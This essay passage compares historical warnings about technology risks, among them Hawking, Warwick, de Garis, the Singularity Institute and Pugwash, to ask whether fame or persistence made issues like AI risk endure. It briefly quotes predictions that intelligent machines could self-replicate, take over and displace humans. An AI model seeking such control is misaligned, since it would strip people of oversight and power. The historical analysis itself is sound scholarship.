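| Obscure, sustained | Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002: misuse of molecular manufacturing | Most of the 2000s | Two founders | Marginal |
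| Obscure, sustained | Lifeboat Foundation | Early 2000s: many threats to survival | Over 20 years | Mostly volunteers | Marginal |
| Obscure, sustained | Hugo de Garis | By 1997: a war over intelligent machines | At least 11 years | Projects to build artificial brains | Marginal |
| Obscure, sustained | Singularity Institute | 2001: AI with the wrong goals | 25 years | About $950,000 spent in 2014 | Lasting issue |
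| Obscure, brief | Samuel Butler | 1863: machines could master people | None at the time | None | Remembered for his later novel |

### The same warning from Hawking, twice

Hawking's case is the best evidence that fame alone isn't enough. On 2 September 2001, the Independent reported on an interview Hawking had given to the German magazine Focus (Carrell, 2001, *Hawking*). He said that computers were doubling their performance every 18 months and might develop intelligence and take over the world. The headline said it was time for "GM people", and several news services reported that he wanted to change human DNA to keep ahead of the machines. Kurzweil was due to answer him on CNN two days later.

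Kurzweil's website then asked Hawking for his original words, and Angelica (2001) posted them to a mailing list in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had written, "There is a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over." He urgently recommended connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought genetic engineering would be slow because people would have to wait about 18 years to see the effect of each change. Angelica posted the correction on 14 September, three days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when few people were probably interested.

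In 2014 Hawking gave much the same warning, and it attracted signatures and money within nine months. He was no more of an authority on AI than before, but Stuart Russell, who was one, had signed the first article with him. Several small institutes were also ready to use the attention, and by then computers could recognize photographs and drive cars.

Stephen Hawking's 2001 and 2014 warnings are an imperfect comparison. In 2001 he was answering a magazine's question about what species might follow humanity, while in 2014 he and his co-authors wrote an article specifically to give the warning. The September 11 attacks would also have drawn attention away from almost any other story in 2001. Still, his fame can't explain why the 2014 warning led to so much more, because he was already famous in 2001.

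### When a brief effort was enough

The biologists who paused some of their DNA experiments in the 1970s are an exception. Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked for the pause in a July 1974 letter. Berg's group never needed a permanent organization because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for much of the research, took over its work and issued safety rules in 1976. Those rules still apply in revised form.

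Joy seems to have hoped for something similar when he suggested that the American Academy take up his concerns. But Berg and his co-signers did the kind of research they were warning about, so they could begin by stopping their own experiments, while Joy had none to stop. They also asked for a pause in particular experiments. The NIH could refuse money to anyone who broke the rules, but the Academy didn't fund nanotechnology or robotics.

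### Where Warwick and de Garis belong

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, repeated his warning too often to be grouped with Joy. At a British Association meeting in September 1995, he said that within fifty years a computer would match some human thinking, and that machines could then copy themselves and eventually displace people. Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, introduced him as one of Britain's leading experts. Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, again predicted the end of human dominance, and Warwick (1998), in *In the Mind of the Machine*, called for an anti-proliferation treaty. *In the Mind of the Machine* (Andrew, 1999), a review with the same title as the book, pointed out that the book was a slightly revised version of Warwick's earlier *March of the Machines*. Salon (1999) described him as the futurist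 British journalists were most likely to quote.

In 1995 Warwick said that people would be left behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains", and he later acted on this by having a doctor put a microchip under his skin. Colton (2000), in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, writing for the committee of Britain's largest AI society, said a badge on Warwick's shirt would have done the same job as the chip. The committee objected to Warwick's giving the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a well-known series for children, and said he was not a spokesman for the field.

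Warwick was therefore prominent with the press but not with experts. Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines* reports that he won over an Edinburgh audience on implants for disabled people but found it harder to convince anyone that computers would take over.

The committee's policy may have mattered more than its opinion of Warwick. Its members wrote that they made no predictions about the long-term future of AI, in order to discourage people like him. This was understandable after decades of inflated promises, but it left the subject to people outside the mainstream, including the few who had just founded the Singularity Institute.

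Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who built artificial brains, is harder to classify. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) summarized a Wired interview in which he predicted a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build superintelligent machines, and "Terrans", who oppose them. A Discovery Channel documentary gave him some television exposure in June 2000. When someone on a mailing list joked that this was Joy's fault, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that de Garis had been doing this long before Joy. He thought both men enjoyed looking concerned on television, and saw "no visible sign" that either cared about preventing the disasters he predicted. Five weeks later, Yudkowsky co-founded the institute.

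De Garis did persist. He described the conflict again in a 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, while directing the China-Brain Project at Xiamen University, and the Lifeboat Foundation's blog has since promoted another interview with him about it. But he was repeating a forecast while working on the technology he said might bring it about. The profile *Hugo de Garis* calls him a "bubbling mass of contradictions" for this reason, and judges Joy's contradiction mild by comparison because Joy worked on different technologies from the ones he feared.

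He was persistent but obscure compared with Joy, so he belongs with the small groups in the table. If persistence required work on preventing the danger, he would not belong in the table, and Warwick would stay only if his implants counted as such work.

### Small groups whose issues faded

The Foresight Institute is the most important of these cases because it resembles the Singularity Institute in many ways. Drexler's group also wanted the dangerous technology to exist. In 1995 it announced a $250,000 prize to encourage people to build the first assembler (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). One of the two main donors was the founder of a nanotechnology company.

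The Foresight Institute was also poor for a long time. It spent about $955,000 from 2010 to 2014, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, roughly a fifth of what MIRI spent in those years. Its 2013 tax return lists no employees. That year it spent $79,091 on conferences and other educational programmes, $44,036 on policy and $22,528 on prizes. The return gives the institute's subject as the development and application of molecular manufacturing, and its description of the main programmes doesn't mention runaway replicators.

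The Foresight Institute's income then rose from about $500,000 in 2020 to $9.4 million in 2024. Its staff page now lists thirteen people, some of them part-time or advisers, including one who manages an "AI Node" in Berlin. The tax data don't show why donors gave, so AI may not be the whole explanation. But the institute had worked on nanotechnology for more than thirty years without becoming rich, and it grew quickly when it had newer subjects to offer and a lot of money was available for AI.

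The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder started in 2002, argued against the most famous part of Joy's warning, the accidental spread of self-replicating machines known as "gray goo". In 2003 it published a web page calling gray goo a small issue. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler wrote a paper explaining that a molecular factory would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, so an accidental outbreak was much less likely than people had thought. The Center was more worried about arms races and deliberate misuse. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo", and in July 2004 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged self-replicating machines too distant to concern regulators.

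So an issue can fade without persistence having failed. The people who had studied runaway replicators longest decided that an accident was fairly easy to avoid, and the public stopped worrying at about the same time. But the arms races those people still feared never got much attention, which was a failure by their own standards.

The Lifeboat Foundation, a Nevada non-profit run mostly by volunteers, took on nearly every threat to human survival, including asteroids, engineered diseases, nanotechnology and AI. Its website has kept material available that might otherwise be hard to find, such as Robert Freitas's paper on runaway replicators. The foundation has lasted more than twenty years without becoming central to any of these subjects, which may be partly because it spread a few volunteers over so many dangers.

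### What Joy's model had that he lacked

Scientists from the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Bulletin still appears, and its Doomsday Clock, introduced in 1947, has given newspapers a regular reason to write about nuclear war.

The Pugwash meetings grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed in 1955. Einstein died before Russell made it public. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, which brought 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project on grounds of conscience, organized the meetings for years and remained involved until his death in 2005. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Joy admired what Pugwash achieved,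 but the role he had offered to take was closer to that of Einstein, who lent his name, than to that of Rotblat, who spent much of his working life on the meetings.

These groups were persistent and had famous members, and governments listened to some of them. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites research crediting nuclear scientists and strategists with a key role in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But everyone also knew the weapon worked, because it had destroyed two cities. Nuclear war would have remained a political issue without the Bulletin or Pugwash, so we can't tell from their survival which of their advantages mattered.

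Martin Rees was Britain's Astronomer Royal when he published his book in 2003, and he was president of the Royal Society from 2005 to 2010. Nine years passed between the book and the Cambridge centre, which newspapers still called a proposal in 2012. Rees shared the initiative with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn. Price has said that Tallinn told him in a Copenhagen taxi how worried he was about AI, and Price then brought Tallinn and Rees together. Tallinn's worry came partly from the Singularity Institute. The institute therefore contributed indirectly to the centre, so its entry in the table and Rees's can't count as independent evidence.

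### What the comparison can and can't settle

Persistence wasn't sufficient to make an issue stick. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and the table has four possible ones. A defender of persistence can object to each, since Foresight promoted assemblers, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology lasted less than a decade, Lifeboat covered too many subjects, and de Garis only repeated himself. But the Singularity Institute set out to build superhuman AI and changed its plans several times, so rules strict enough to exclude Foresight would also exclude the institute's early years.

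The institute also shows that prominence isn't needed at the start. But it had a rich patron within six years, and few AI specialists took the issue seriously until famous people took it up. Nothing in the table shows that an obscure group can succeed without famous supporters.

It is harder to say whether persistence was necessary. Berg's biologists won lasting attention for an issue in two years, but only because the NIH continued the work, so someone persisted even if the biologists didn't. Every lasting issue in the table had people paid to work on it. That is partly true by definition, and it can't show that the people who gave the warning had to be the ones who continued the work.

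The outcomes in the table also overlap. Joy, Hawking, Warwick, de Garis and the Singularity Institute all warned about intelligent machines, an issue that now has money, jobs and laws. If they are judged by what happened to the issue, all five succeeded. The institute gets more credit only if later researchers and donors used its work and not Warwick's. That has to be judged from citations, donations and careers rather than from the table, and they favour the institute over the other four.

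Another way to compare these cases is with a list Belfield uses, by the political scientist Mai'a Cross, of five conditions that help communities of experts persuade governments: the issue is uncertain and already in the news; the experts have access to the people who decide; there are good data and institutions with compatible aims; the experts arrive early, while the questions are still technical; and they are more credible and united than their opponents. Neither fame nor long service is on the list, though both can help with access and credibility.

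Berg's group met nearly all of these conditions. Joy had news coverage and some access to officials, but nanotechnology specialists were far more united than his supporters. Warwick failed mainly on credibility. The conditions explain these three cases better than the length of the campaigns does, although it is easier to see that a group was credible and united after it has won. Belfield worked at Rees's centre and was writing about a community he belonged to.

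### The warnings nobody remembers

The table includes only one obscure person who gave a single warning, Samuel Butler, and he isn't typical. On 13 June 1863, when he was a young sheep farmer, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter he had signed "Cellarius". As Pueyo recounts, Butler observed that technology was evolving incomparably faster than living things, and concluded that unless humanity abandoned industrialization, people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People still read the letter because Butler later became a well-known novelist and used the idea in *Erewhon* in 1872. Equally good letters by people who stayed obscure may have been forgotten.

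This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted long enough to be noticed. To learn whether persistence helps, we would need to compare the success rates of persistent groups and one-off warnings. One of the five obscure, sustained cases in the table succeeded, but if another 95 such groups closed without leaving a record, the true rate is one in a hundred. If obscure one-off warnings succeeded at the same rate, persistence made no difference.

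The bias can also make persistence look less effective than it was. An organization that fails usually leaves tax returns and a website, while a person who fails after one letter leaves almost nothing, so we see several persistent failures and hardly any brief ones. If thousands of unknown people each gave a single warning and none had any effect, persistent groups would have a real advantage even if only one in a hundred succeeded.

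Little-known people who won quickly had some other source of power. Belfield notes that in April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a military AI programme that had become public in March. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles for its use of AI. Few of the signers were famous, but skilled AI workers were scarce, and losing many of them would have hurt Google. The victory only partly lasted, because in 2025 the company removed its promise not to build AI for weapons from those principles.

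### What people say drew them in

Asking people how they entered the field might show whether fame or persistence mattered more. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes the most detailed attempt, Open Philanthropy's autumn 2020 survey of 217 people, most of them doing or interested in "longtermist" work, which tries to improve the far future and includes AI safety. In one measure of what had most increased the good they expected to do, respondents gave about 40 percent of the credit to organizations, 30 percent to particular people they had dealt with, 15 percent to books and other content, and 10 percent to meetup groups and discussion platforms.

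The survey results seem to support the case for persistence. The influences that did well on several measures included 80,000 Hours (a charity that gives career advice), Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong did slightly less well. About 36 percent of respondents had first encountered these ideas through someone they knew, and no single person had introduced more than two of them. That sort of word of mouth depends on a community where people meet.

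But the survey could hardly have shown a strong effect from celebrities. Rose asked in detail about 34 influences, all in or close to the effective altruism movement, and Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew. Someone who read about Hawking in 2014 and joined a university laboratory probably would not have been invited. The typical respondent first encountered the ideas in about 2015, just after the famous endorsements, when both causes were present. People also tend to remember the friend or book that persuaded them more readily than the news story that made the subject respectable.

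Rose acknowledges that the data mainly cover success stories. Respondents reported bad experiences with rationalist organizations and writings more often than with others, and anyone those groups had driven away completely would not have been in the sample. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, based on conversations with eleven researchers, also warns of survivorship bias.

Other surveys offer even less direct evidence. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* includes one from early 2021 by the group AI Safety Support, in which 120 people answered a question about what help they needed. An organizer estimated that half of those who took the survey came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Because that estimate is about how people found the survey, it only suggests how they first learned about AI safety.

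Interviews with AI researchers outside the movement are more revealing. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, spoke to nearly a hundred of them and found that only 39 percent had heard of AI alignment, although the institute that claims to have pioneered it had been working for about two decades. About half of those who answered a follow-up five or six months later said the conversation had lastingly changed their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Even so, they suggest that a patient stranger could interest specialists in the problem without being famous, and that few had tried.

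The largest donors are too few for a survey to be much use, and two of them have given different reasons. Tallinn credited the Singularity Institute, which suggests that persistence mattered, while Musk pointed to the eminent signatories of the 2015 letter, which suggests that prominence did.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Better evidence would come from warnings selected without regard to how they turned out. The archives of SL4 and the Extropians list still hold thousands of messages from 2000, many by people who are now forgotten. A historian could collect every message that warned about a new technology, add warnings from that year's newspaper articles and letters, and find out what each writer did next. This sample would include the failed warnings that the existing evidence lacks. Comparing writers who began with similar reputations would then show whether those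 who kept working did better.

Grant competitions, such as the one the Future of Life Institute held in 2015, come closer to an experiment, because applicants who narrowly missed a grant were probably much like those who narrowly won one. If the winners were still working on AI safety ten years later and the others had left, steady funding kept the winners in the field. If both groups stayed, their interest probably came from something else, such as progress in AI.

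Randomized trials could measure the effect of fame. Researchers could give people the same warning under a famous name, an unknown name or no name, and ask about it again several months later. This would show whether Hawking's name changes minds, but not whether the people persuaded would go on to start an institute, which Joy's readers didn't do.

Progress in AI is the hardest cause to isolate because everyone experienced it at the same time. One could look for AI researchers who had no contact with the institute's circle, perhaps because they worked in another language, and find out when they began to worry. If their concern rose after each big technical advance, as Geoffrey Hinton says his did, people would have needed little help to become worried. If they worried only after translations of Bostrom's book or reports of the open letters reached them, people needed someone to explain what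 the advances meant.
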